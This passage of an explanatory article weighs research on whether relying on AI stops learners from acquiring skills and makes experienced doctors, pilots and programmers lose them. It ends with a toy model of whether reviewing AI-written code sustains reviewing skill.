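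It is less clear what the ChatGPT users failed to take in, because the recall test mixed general programming concepts with details of the students' own solutions. After 48 hours, 12 of the 29 ChatGPT users could not recall any line they had submitted, compared with one of the 26 others. Failing to remember a program is closer to comprehension debt than to a lack of skill, since a student can learn what a loop does without remembering a particular loop they wrote. Bergh and Vassar also cite an earlier experiment with Python beginners, in which AI improved performance and had no significant effect on retention, immediately or a week later.

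### Tutors and polyp detectors

If students learn less because AI does the thinking for them, an AI that leaves the thinking to them should do less harm. An experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey tested this by randomising the kind of AI. According to Knowledge at Wharton, one group practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, another with a chatbot that used teachers' input to give hints instead of answers, and a third with only textbooks and notes. PsyPost reports that students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the third group on practice problems but 17% lower on a later exam without AI. Students with the hint-giving chatbot did about as well on the exam as those who had used no AI.

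This is better evidence than the patterns of use, because the students did not choose which version they got. It shows that a change in design can prevent the harm. It gives weaker support to the claim that AI tutors improve learning, since students with the tutor learned no more than those with a textbook.

Some of the most encouraging evidence comes from doctors learning colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had trained with AI that draws a box around suspected growths with three who had trained without it. After training, each doctor performed their first 1,000 examinations without AI. The AI-trained doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others.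 The AI-trained doctors also took about a minute longer over each examination.

The study covered 6,000 patients but only six doctors. The doctors all worked at one centre, they were not randomly assigned to training, and their mentors may have differed. Even if all three AI-trained doctors had outperformed all three of the others, that would happen by chance one time in twenty. There was also no clear difference in detecting advanced adenomas, though the data on those were poor.

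Still, trainees may plausibly learn from this AI when they don't from a chatbot. The detector flags a spot, but the trainee still has to steer the camera, look at the spot and decide whether the alert is false. An assistant that writes a whole program leaves a beginner with much less to do. Orzeszko and colleagues think that even the false alarms helped, because checking them made the trainees more careful.

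A junior developer could similarly write the invoice function themselves and have the AI say only that something is wrong with the discount. An article in Information Age suggests using AI as a "cognitive mirror" that asks questions and makes the learner explain, and leaving it chores such as formatting citations. Wu and colleagues suggest interfaces that delay help or encourage a first attempt. These ideas fit the evidence, but the Turkish experiment is the only study cited here that randomly assigned learners to a more restrained assistant and then tested them without it.

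### From an hour to a career

A programmer who learned less about Trio in an hour may catch up the next time a project needs it. Shen and Tamkin's participants also had little reason to learn the library, unlike an employee who will use it all year. But programmers spend much of their careers working with tools that are new to them, and one who delegates that work to AI could fall further behind each time.

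How much learners lose by using AI depends heavily on what they do with the time it saves. In Bergh and Vassar's experiment, the ChatGPT users' recall score was 77% of the other group's, so they would need to do about 1.3 times as many problems to learn as much, assuming each problem teaches the same amount. They worked fast enough to do almost 1.5 times as many. But the 1.3 estimate is right only if everything they recalled was newly learned. If all the students could have scored 20% beforehand, the ChatGPT users gained 21 points and the others 33, and the ChatGPT users would need to do nearly 1.6 times as many problems, more than the saved time allows. The experiment had no test beforehand, so it can't show which estimate is closer. An employer also might not let a junior developer spend the saved time on practice.

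Longer studies provide weaker evidence about cause. Rogelberg (2026), in *Study finds AI boosted homework scores 18%*, describes a study of more than 26,000 secondary-school students in China, which followed them for 30 months (TechBriefly, 2026). Students who took up AI finished homework about 30% faster and got better marks for it, but their monthly exam scores fell by about 20% within six months. About 80% of the loss was among students who completed assignments unusually quickly. One would expect this if AI replaced practice, but students who rushed their homework may also have been losing interest in school for other reasons.

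A study by Rismanchian and colleagues, described in FutureEd's *From the Field*, found that after ChatGPT appeared, the share of word problems that students answered correctly on supervised mathematics placement tests fell from about 80% to about 60%. Their results on graphing problems, which chatbots were less able to do for them, did not fall. A general decline, such as one caused by school closures during the pandemic, should have affected both. The researchers did not observe who used AI, so something else that affected only word problems could explain the drop.

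These studies make it harder to dismiss the results of the one-hour experiments as temporary, but they concern school mathematics, not professional work. Even for schools, the University of Sydney (2026) reports that a review of 271 studies found major gaps in the evidence on longer-term learning. The programmers and students in the experiments used chatbots, and Shen and Tamkin expect a larger effect from coding agents, which require even less from the user.

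### Whether people still need the skill

Never acquiring a skill may not matter if AI will always be available, just as few people mind that they can't work out square roots by hand. Shen and Tamkin partly agree. They expect remembering the exact form of a command to matter less as AI coding tools spread. They left code writing out of their quiz so that syntax errors, which an AI query or a web search can easily correct, would affect the scores less. The quiz tested the abilities they considered most important for supervising AI.

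That makes their result more worrying. A company can do without a programmer who remembers Trio's commands, provided the AI writes them correctly, but it is harder to do without anyone who can tell why a program fails. The AI users fell furthest behind on that skill. They could ask another AI system to look for faults, but they would have to judge its answer too. The square-root argument works best where there is an easy and reliable check, as with a formal proof. It is much weaker for the invoice function, whose tests all passed.

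Beginners may not need to learn everything in the old way. The colonoscopy trainees practised looking and deciding, as a reviewer does, and they seem to have learned this while using AI. A junior developer might likewise learn to review by looking for errors planted in an agent's code, without first writing thousands of routine functions. None of these experiments tested that, because they compared people who did a task with AI and people who did it without, and nobody in either group trained as a reviewer.

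## Experienced professionals who may lose the skill

An experienced doctor or programmer already has the knowledge that a beginner who relies on AI may never acquire. But skills fade without practice, so experienced professionals who hand part of their job to AI risk losing their skill at that part.

### What would show a loss

To show that AI caused a loss, researchers would have to test the same people without AI twice, before and after a period of using it. They would also have to test similar people who had not used it. The effect of AI is then:

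(change in the AI users' score) − (change in the comparison group's score)

Suppose ten developers catch 60% of the seeded errors in a set of code changes, and after a year of working with coding agents, they catch 52% in a similar set. Ten other developers, who worked without agents all year, drop from 61% to 57%, perhaps because the second set was harder. The loss due to AI is then 8 − 4 = 4 percentage points, half of the AI users' total drop.

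The earlier test helps researchers distinguish people who have declined from people who were always weaker, and the comparison group helps them separate the effect of AI from that of anything else that changed during the year. Participants also need a good reason to try, because researchers could otherwise mistake a lack of effort for lost skill.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) describes how to study skill loss in a workplace. Researchers would randomise the order in which groups of teams receive an AI tool, using the teams still waiting as the comparison group, and then test people's ability to find errors without the tool. The paper treats before-and-after comparisons as a cheaper complement. The best-known evidence comes from comparisons of this kind. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) searched four medical databases and found direct evidence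 of lost clinical skill in only one study, which he classes as an early signal.

### The fall in detection in Poland

That study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), followed 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average. In late 2021 the centres installed AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. It switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the doctors had it on some days and not on others.

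The researchers compared unaided examinations from roughly the three months before the installation with those from the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The study tested the same doctors without AI before and after they began using it, but it had no comparison group, and other things changed that winter. On January 1, 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres gave the freed appointments to patients on their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection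 rate of precancerous growths*, suggests that this heavier workload could have lowered the detection rate. A comparison with centres that didn't use AI, which would have gone through the same suspension, could have shown how much difference it made.

The patients differed too. Those examined after the installation were slightly younger (median age 59, compared with 62) and more of them were men (45%, compared with 38%). Older patients and men have more adenomas, so these two differences would have opposite effects, and adjusting for them barely changed the result. But Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, argues that other differences probably remain. More than a third of the examinations had no recorded reason. Zhou also notes that the study did not report withdrawal time, which is how long the doctor inspects the bowel while pulling the camera out. Doctors who hurried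 because of a full schedule would find fewer adenomas without having lost any skill.

The results on days with AI also suggest that something other than lost skill affected detection. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on those days, compared with 28.4% when they worked unaided before AI was installed. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by about eight percentage points. If the doctors had only become worse at working alone, their results with AI should at least have matched their old ones. A change that affected days both with and without AI, such as different patients or a heavier workload, would explain this more easily, though the difference could also be chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the trials exaggerate the benefit of AI, because the doctors who worked without it in those trials may have been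 using it at other times.

The study's secondary outcomes are weaker evidence against a loss of skill than they seem. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports another common objection, that these outcomes did not significantly decline and that this is hard to reconcile with a real loss. But the average number of adenomas found per examination fell by about 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, nearly the same as the 21% drop in the main measure. The count varies more from patient to patient, so this drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.071). Advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, stayed at about 0.06 per examination, but they were so rare that the data are compatible with a fall of almost half.

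The doctors had hardly stopped practising, which is a better reason to doubt that they forgot how to find adenomas. They performed 648 unaided examinations in the second period, only 18% fewer than in the first, and the researchers excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the installation from that count. Osmani also questions whether a skill built up over 27 years could fade in three months.

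If AI did cause the fall, a change in habits seems more likely than forgetting. Budzyń and colleagues think that doctors who are used to AI may become less motivated and less focused when it is off. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the image less when they used AI. In a letter about the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term *skill reallocation*. They suggest that doctors may put less effort into scanning for growths and more into exposing the whole lining of the bowel and deciding what to do about any growths they find. The study did not measure whether doctors got better at those tasks. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as hypothesis-generating.

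### No clear change in Norway

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Each was supposed to perform at least 100 colonoscopies per phase, but some of the inexperienced doctors did far fewer in the last.

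| | Poland | Norway, experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 |
| What counted as a detection | At least one adenoma of any size | At least one polyp (growth) that the doctor judged to be 5 mm or larger |
| Timing of the later unaided examinations | While doctors still used AI on other days | After the AI had been removed |
| Detection without AI, before | 28.4% | 28.3% |
| Detection without AI, after | 22.4% | 27.2% |
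| Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | 0.70 (0.55 to 0.90) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

The odds ratio compares the odds of a detection after AI use with the odds before it, so 1 means no change. The interval for Norway includes 1, and Pedersen and colleagues report observing no deskilling.

The experienced doctors could still have lost about five percentage points without the study detecting it, nearly as much as the six-point fall in Poland. A detection rate of 28.3% corresponds to odds of 0.283 / 0.717, or about 0.395. Multiplying this by 0.76, the lower end of the interval, gives odds of 0.300, or a detection rate of about 23.1%. The data are equally compatible with a gain of about two points.

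The two results also conflict less than they seem to. An odds ratio of 0.8 lies inside both intervals, and if AI had the same effect in both countries, chance would produce a difference this large about 8% of the time.

With only six experienced doctors, one person can change the average considerably. One doctor's detection rate rose from 14.3% to 27.7%, based on just 47 examinations in the last phase, while the other five doctors' rate fell from 29.6% to 27.2%. Excluding a doctor for improving would be unfair, but an average that depends so much on one person is not very reassuring. A study would need about 3,400 examinations in each phase, roughly three times as many as the experienced doctors performed, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 25%.

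The seven inexperienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of patients before using AI, 39.5% with it, and 36.3% after it was removed. The last figure overstates their progress because the doctors with lower rates performed few examinations in that phase. Adjusted for differences between doctors, the odds of finding such a polyp after removal were 1.03 times those before AI. The doctors were also still learning, and the last phase came on average well over a year after the first, so ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss of skill.

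The choice of measure may partly explain the contrast between the countries. Pedersen and colleagues mention the criticism that AI mainly helps doctors find very small polyps. Doctors who had come to rely on it might miss more of those, but the Norwegian study did not count polyps under 5 mm.

Pedersen and colleagues put more weight on timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the experienced Norwegian doctors did their final examinations an average of about four months after the ones with AI. Any decline might have disappeared by then. The Norwegian doctors may also never have relied on the AI, in which case it was unlikely to erode their skill. The experienced ones found no more polyps with it than without it, and some of the doctors found its sound alerts disturbing.

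Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a single Japanese centre where half of the examination units had AI, so doctors continued to work both with and without it, as in Poland. Across 4,712 examinations over three years, detection without AI did not decline. Continued exposure to AI therefore doesn't always lower unaided performance. But this study had no comparison group that never used AI either, and three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the results reassuring but notes that developers of the AI system were among the researchers.

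The share of patients in whom doctors find an adenoma may also be the wrong measure. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the examinations without AI. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. Such distraction would be a harm from using the tool, not a loss of skill, but it could go unnoticed if the adenoma detection rate stayed steady.

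### Pilots, accountants and the skills that fade fastest

Research on skill loss is much older than modern AI. Airlines have long relied on automation for much of the flying. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested how this had affected pilots' ability to fly by hand. They asked experienced pilots to fly a simulator with less and less automation, until the pilots had to work out for themselves where they were and where they should be going.

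The pilots could still read their instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well. They had more trouble with the thinking, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display (Werfelman, 2015, *Use It or Lose It*). Casner told Inside Science that building and updating this mental picture is "flat-out intellectual work", and that the more worrying problems appeared there.

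The study shows which skills were weak but not how much the pilots had lost, because Casner and colleagues had no earlier test of the same pilots and no comparison group that had flown with less automation. Some of the pilots may never have been good at navigating without a map.

Training experiments give a better idea of how fast skills fade. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined 189 results from 53 articles about people who learned a skill and then stopped using it. Average performance showed almost no loss immediately after training, but had fallen by 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical person would then do worse than about 92% of people tested straight after training.

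People lost skill at cognitive tasks faster than at physical ones, and at tasks that required accuracy faster than at tasks that required speed. They also lost skill at artificial tasks faster than at natural ones, so laboratory results may exaggerate the loss at work. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a much larger analysis with 1,344 results from 457 reports, covers skills that involve some movement. It found that the loss grew by about 0.08 standard deviations a month on measures of accuracy and 0.06 on measures of speed.

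These figures probably overstate what an experienced professional would lose by using AI. They describe people who stopped practising completely, often soon after learning the skill, whereas the Polish doctors had decades of practice and kept examining patients without AI. Practising a skill well beyond the point of mastery, which psychologists call *overlearning*, helps preserve it.

Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, describes a 2018 study by information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his team. A group of accountants had used automated, non-AI accounting software for more than a decade. By the time the software was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

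The accountants' work is closer to a typical office job than flying or colonoscopy is, and ten years is a more realistic test of forgetting than three months. But this is a single case, found after the fact, and there is no measure of how well the accountants had done those tasks before. Over a decade, some of the people who knew the work may also have left, and their replacements may never have learned it. The case is therefore good evidence that an organisation can lose the ability to do its own routine work without noticing until the software is gone, but weaker evidence of how quickly any one person forgets.

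Other tools have had mixed effects. Margondai and colleagues cite research in which people who habitually used satellite navigation had worse spatial memory and a steeper decline over three years, but people with a poor sense of direction may use it more. The paper also cites reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. Those studies concern learners, not experienced professionals, but they are a reason not to assume that every tool that takes over some mental work weakens its users.

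### What professionals worry about

Many professionals believe their skills are at risk. Lenharo reports a 2026 survey of American health-care workers in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians were worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. The News International's *Is AI deskilling you?* (2026) reports that half of more than 70 senior executives surveyed by Boston Consulting Group said critical skills, including judgement and the ability to evaluate solutions, were eroding in their organisations. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* reports an international survey of how lung specialists perceive the risk.

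None of these surveys tested anyone's skill. Respondents' worry may come from news coverage of the Polish study as much as from experience at work, and the executives gave their impressions of whole organisations. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) notes that professionals may not realise how much skill they have lost and often play it down when asked. Surveys could therefore overstate or understate the loss of skill.

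Research on programmers has the same gap. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) asked professional engineers twice, six months apart, how they thought AI affected their focus, productivity and experience of the job. Ninety-five people answered both times. A short test without AI each time would have provided some direct evidence about their skill. Margondai and colleagues write that causal evidence of skill loss in software engineering is still pending.

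### From polyps to memos and code

Looking for polyps is in some ways like reviewing a memo or a code change. The doctor and the reviewer both search mostly sound material for a few problems that take experience to recognise. They usually don't find out promptly about the ones they missed.

However, an attentive doctor can see a polyp if the camera passes over it. Noticing that a draft reply to a patient lacks a question is more like the pilots' task of keeping track of their position without a map. If the findings about pilots and training apply to office work, a reviewer who stopped practising would probably lose the ability to notice such omissions sooner than the ability to spot a misplaced comma. Nobody has tested this by measuring reviewers' skills before and after they adopted AI.

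A polyp detector also takes over a different part of the job than a system that drafts memos or writes code. The detector does some of the searching, which is the ability that the Polish and Norwegian studies measured. The drafting system does the writing and leaves a person to search for errors, often more than before. The colonoscopy results therefore can't show whether people who stop writing become worse at reviewing. They are more relevant to a developer who waits for an AI code reviewer to mark suspicious lines and then reads mainly those, because that developer gets less practice at searching.

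A decline would also be harder to notice in an office than in a hospital. Hospitals can track how often each doctor finds an adenoma, but few companies know what share of the faults in a memo their managers catch. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately, and schedule regular periods of work with the AI off. Similarly, a software team could switch off its AI reviewer a few times a year and have each developer review several changes containing deliberately planted errors. If the team started these tests before adopting the AI reviewer, it would have the "before" scores that the accounting case lacked.

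## Whether people who stop making the work become worse at reviewing it

Without a before-and-after test of reviewers, the case that they will get worse rests on an argument, which some engineers find obvious and others reject:

1. Judging a piece of work draws on the skill of making such work.
2. AI reduces how much making people do.
3. Skills decline without practice.
4. Reviewing does not replace the practice of making.
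5. Reviewers do not notice their own decline.

If the first four premises are true, people who let AI do the work will slowly become worse at reviewing it. If the fifth is also true, the decline is more dangerous, because people who don't notice it have no reason to practise more or ask for help.

### Control rooms in 1983

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, made this argument about the people who run automated factories and aircraft. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skills that the operator no longer practises. After years of watching, a formerly expert operator may overcorrect and make the process oscillate around its target. The operator also needs to know how the plant behaves, and Bainbridge argues that people acquire this knowledge only by using it and seeing the results, so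 classroom lessons are a poor substitute.

Some of Bainbridge's contemporaries worried that automated plants worked well only because their operators had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would never do so. The last irony in Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" is that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

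*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies this reasoning to people who oversee AI agents. *The generative paradox* (2026) extends it from individuals to whole professions. It describes a "capability-stock paradox", in which each decision to delegate a task may be sensible, but together these decisions can leave too few experts to supervise AI, recover from its failures and teach their successors.

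Bainbridge's operators may go for days without having to do anything, while a developer who reviews agents' code reads and judges it all day. Comparing the two therefore makes most sense where reviewers approve most work at a glance.

### Whether judging needs the skill of making

A practitioner quoted in the Carnegie Mellon study by Agarwal and colleagues asks, "How can you review what you do not yet know how to build?" The debugging scores in Shen and Tamkin's experiment suggested that making things does teach people where those things go wrong. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) draws on an August 2025 survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, and interviews with 53 of them. A security engineer recalled that Claude had proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like an idea from a talented junior colleague. The engineer may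 have learned to recognise such ideas by building systems or, just as plausibly, by reviewing junior colleagues' work.

People can also lose one part of a skill and keep another. In *Stack Underflow*, an essay in The New Atlantis, Malouf (2026) describes taking a coding test after more than a decade as a programmer. Malouf could explain the solution, and even have taught it, but got stuck almost at once when trying to write it, and gave up. Malouf offers this as a warning and asks how to manage work while forgetting how to do it. But Malouf still had a high-level knowledge of architecture, and explaining a solution is closer to reviewing than writing one is, so the story is better evidence that people forget how to write code than that they forget how to judge it.

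How much this premise matters depends on the kind of error. To find the error in the online shop's invoice function, a reviewer needs to know how the shop stores discounts, which doesn't require being able to write the function. But a reviewer who has never written billing code may not think to check the units. Of the parts of evaluative expertise, knowing where such work usually fails probably depends most on having made it, and knowing what the work is for probably depends least.

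### Less making and fading skill

There is fairly good evidence that people practise making the work less when they use AI, at least among programmers. In Vella and Blincoe's survey of professional engineers, 82% said they spent less time writing code when they used an AI assistant. Their work shifted modestly towards checking. Vella and Blincoe propose the term "supervisory engineering work" for directing AI, evaluating its output and correcting it. They collected these answers in October 2024 and April 2025, when assistants did less on their own than today's agents, so the shift is probably larger now.

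Less time writing doesn't always mean less practice, though. Anthropic's staff estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their work, but that 27% of this work would not have happened without it, so delegating that portion didn't reduce their practice. Still, if both estimates are right, they used Claude in about half of the work they would have done anyway. Most of them also said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work, so in 2025 they were still doing much of the thinking.

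The premise that skills fade without practice has the strongest support, from decades of research on training. TechRadar's *'Skills you stop exercising are going to go away'* quotes Addy Osmani, an engineer at Anthropic, who expects them to disappear "probably faster than you might guess". How far this applies to programmers who keep reading code is less certain. The colonoscopy studies have produced conflicting results on whether doctors lose skill when AI does some of the searching. One engineer Anthropic interviewed was sure of losing skill but not worried, because "those skills could come back if they ever needed to".

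That engineer may be right. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) describe irreversible decline caused by AI as a hypothesis and an open question, because the early studies show mainly short-term differences. A programmer who can relearn a language in a week has lost little by forgetting it. But a reviewer has to recognise a fault during the review, and may not find out that they have anything to relearn.

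### What reviewing teaches

Ekrem (2026), in *If you stop writing code, you also get worse at reviewing it*, argues that programmers have forgotten that people have to practise, which every other craft takes for granted. Ekrem imagines the jazz guitarist John Scofield giving up the guitar to tell other people how to play, and listening until the result sounds good enough for a record. Ekrem also imagines an author who stops writing and mostly reads AI-generated prose.

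These examples support a different conclusion from the one in the essay's title. Scofield would certainly play worse, and Ekrem expects the author to write worse, but it doesn't follow that Scofield would get worse at hearing a wrong note or the author at spotting a weak chapter. The essay cites no measurements of either skill. It makes a stronger point about how people review when Ekrem asks developers who say they review everything Claude writes whether they really read even half of it. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who use coding agents, 69% agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with the code.

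Others think reviewing is itself good practice. One practitioner in the Carnegie Mellon sample writes that reviewing agents' pull requests "develops a critical eye for subtle bugs". This is plausible, because people usually improve at whatever they practise, and a reviewer sees far more code in a week than anyone could write. On that reasoning, reviewing might train reviewers better than making does. But reviewers often don't get the quick feedback that programmers get when their own code crashes.

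The available studies give this view only indirect support. In *AI-Assisted Code Review as a Scaffold for Code Quality and Self-Regulated Learning* (2026), students said they had learned from an AI code reviewer, but the study had no comparison group of students who learned another way. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) had students change an existing codebase with and without Copilot. They performed much better with Copilot but did not understand the code any better overall. The students who understood it best had inspected and revised the code repeatedly. More capable students may inspect code more, but it makes sense that a person learns more from reviewing code closely than from skimming it.

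The distinction between cognitive offloading and cognitive surrender may explain why. Osmani points out in *Cognitive Surrender* that people who surrender have no answer of their own to compare with the AI's. A reviewer who works out what a change should do and then looks for differences practises many of the same skills as a programmer, while one who just reads along and agrees gets very little practice.

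Another reply is that the skill shifts to other work instead of disappearing. Several of Anthropic's engineers compared AI to earlier changes in programming. Programmers once had to manage a computer's memory by hand, but modern languages do this automatically, so programmers now think about the product instead. One engineer pointed out that, as a result, most programmers no longer understand memory in depth.

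The comparison is imperfect because people have to review what agents write, while the software that translates modern languages for the computer is so reliable that almost nobody reviews its output. Agarwal and colleagues also propose that when reviewers concentrate on intent and architecture, comprehension debt grows even if they review attentively. The shop's faulty discount is a small example, since a reviewer could approve the function's purpose and its place in the design without noticing the units.

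### A loop that feeds itself

Several of the Carnegie Mellon propositions form a loop. Agents produce more code, so each reviewer has more to read, reads it less closely, and learns less from reviewing. Reviewers also spend less time programming and get less useful comments on their own code, which weakens their programming and, through it, their reviewing. They then find it harder to review the next batch in depth.

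The same theory includes an opposing link, in which AI tools that help with review make reviewers more capable. This could break the loop, but the gain may disappear without the tool. The whole theory, including the loop, comes from practitioners' accounts and remains untested. It is a useful list of things to measure, but many people describing a link doesn't show how strong it is.

### A small model of the disagreement

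A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the value of reviewing as practice. Suppose that skill at reviewing runs from 0 to 1, and that each year people lose a tenth of it and regain some through practice:

next year's skill = 0.9 × this year's skill + 0.09 × [m + ρ(1 − m)]

Here m is the share of working time a person spends making things, and the rest goes on reviewing. The Greek letter ρ (rho) is how much an hour of reviewing trains them compared with an hour of making. Skill stops changing when the yearly loss equals the yearly gain:

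steady skill = 0.9 × [m + ρ(1 − m)]

| Value of reviewing as practice | Making 80% of the time | Making 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| ρ = 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| ρ = 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.82 |

Someone who moves from mostly making to mostly reviewing eventually loses more than half of their skill if reviewing is poor practice, and about 7% if it is nearly as good as making. Ekrem in effect claims that ρ is low, while the practitioner with the critical eye in effect claims that it is high. If reviewing trains reviewers better than making does, ρ is above 1 and their skill rises.

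These numbers are illustrative, and no study appears to have measured ρ. ρ probably varies by person and task, and it should be higher for someone who reviews carefully and finds out what they missed.

If the model is right, short studies may not settle the matter. When ρ is 0.3, a person's skill eventually falls from 0.77 to 0.33, but after the first year it is still 0.73. A researcher who tested reviewers after a year could easily mistake the start of a large decline for noise.

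The Carnegie Mellon loop would make things worse, because ρ would also fall. If ρ always equals the reviewer's current skill, weaker reviewers learn less from each review, and skill settles at 0.9m / (0.1 + 0.9m). A person who makes things 80% of the time settles at 0.88. If they cut this to 10%, they would settle at 0.80 if ρ stayed at 0.88, but at 0.47 if ρ fell with their skill.

### Tests of checking ability

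The closest experiment to a test of reviewers is *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), which asked people to judge whether news items, each a headline and a picture, were real or AI-generated. In each of three sessions over four weeks, participants judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged them again. Then they judged new items without the chatbot. Of the 105 people recruited, 67 finished all three sessions and passed the attention checks.

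| Judgements | Result |
|---|---|
| After discussing the same items with the chatbot | 21 points more accurate than before the discussion, on average |
| New items, just after using the chatbot | 15.3 points less accurate in week 4 than in week 0 |
| Items at the start of a session, before using the chatbot | 6.8 points less accurate in week 4 than in week 0, which could be chance |

The 15-point decline got the most attention. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes it as a decline since before the study started, but both scores come from just after people had used the chatbot. The scores from the start of each session are a better guide to lasting skill, and they fell by less than half as much. Rani and colleagues suggest that tiredness or short-term dependence on the chatbot may explain some of the difference.

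The decline just after participants used the chatbot came almost entirely from fake items. They judged real ones about as well as before. If they had only become more willing to call everything real, they should have done better on the real items. They may therefore have become worse at seeing what was wrong with the fakes, a skill reviewers also need.

The main weakness is that no group spent the month judging news without a chatbot. Participants might have become bored and careless even without one. The chatbot also took over the checking, and nobody in the study made anything. The results therefore apply more to people who rely on an AI reviewer than to people who stop writing code but still review it themselves, and they provide little evidence about ρ.

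Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, says a better test would randomly assign people to four groups. The first sees the AI's verdict on a claim before judging it, and the second sees the evidence and must judge the claim before seeing the verdict. The third checks similar claims without AI, and the fourth spends the same amount of time on something unrelated. One or two weeks later, everyone judges new claims without AI.

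Trattner uses an invented example to show why a study needs both groups without AI. If people score 70% after practising with AI, 70% after practising without it and 60% after no practice, then practising with AI did no harm compared with ordinary practice and helped considerably compared with no practice. A study with only one of these comparisons would miss the other result. Trattner also warns that failing to find a difference is not evidence that two groups are equal. Researchers have to decide beforehand how small a difference would count as none, and test enough people to rule out a larger one.

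The same design could measure ρ. Researchers would randomly assign developers to spend some months writing code, reviewing agents' code, or doing neither, and then have them all look for planted errors in new code. If *M*, *R* and *N* are the shares of errors that the three groups find,

ρ ≈ (*R* − *N*) / (*M* − *N*)

Suppose the developers who wrote code find 70% of the errors, those who reviewed it find 67% and those who did neither find 60%. Then ρ is 7 / 10, or 0.7. An error of three points in the reviewers' score would move this estimate to 0.4 or 1. Such a trial would need a lot of developers, and few companies would let a third of them stop working with code for months. A simpler trial would compare only the first two groups. It would show which kind of practice was better but wouldn't give a value for ρ.

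### Whether reviewers notice

People easily notice that they can no longer write code, because they get stuck or the program fails. Malouf noticed almost immediately. Reviewers who have got worse have no such signal, because code looks sound to them when they miss a fault in it. They may find out when the fault causes trouble, but by then they may have approved hundreds of other changes.

Little direct evidence shows that people misjudge their own ability to check. In the MIT study, about a quarter of participants felt they were getting better at detecting fake news while performance declined. The other three quarters did not report feeling this, so the result is weak evidence that people are generally unaware of a decline.

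For *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over six months, with 21, 36 and then 23 participants. Each time, participants worked on four math problems of increasing difficulty, and those who used ChatGPT said whether they thought the answer was right and whether they could prove it.

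In the last survey, 47.8% solved the hardest problem. The share who believed their answer was right was about 35 points higher, which suggests overconfidence, although only ChatGPT users answered the question about belief. But the share who thought they could prove their answer was about 14 points lower than the share who believed it. Some people therefore knew they were relying on an answer they could not check, which is weak evidence against the premise that reviewers are unaware of their limits.

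Confidence in checking difficult answers also declined over the six months. The decline may reflect a loss of skill, a more realistic view of the same skill, or a change in who answered, since the share of students among respondents rose from 43% to 61%. The researchers did not test whether respondents could verify answers, but suggest doing so with AI solutions that contain deliberate errors.

Many engineers suspect that using AI to write code makes them worse at reviewing it. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision", because supervising Claude takes the same coding skills that people may lose by using it. One engineer was more worried about being unable to use AI safely than about being unable to work without it. But engineers with such worries would still need a test with known errors to find out whether their own reviewing has declined, and by how much.

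### Remedies

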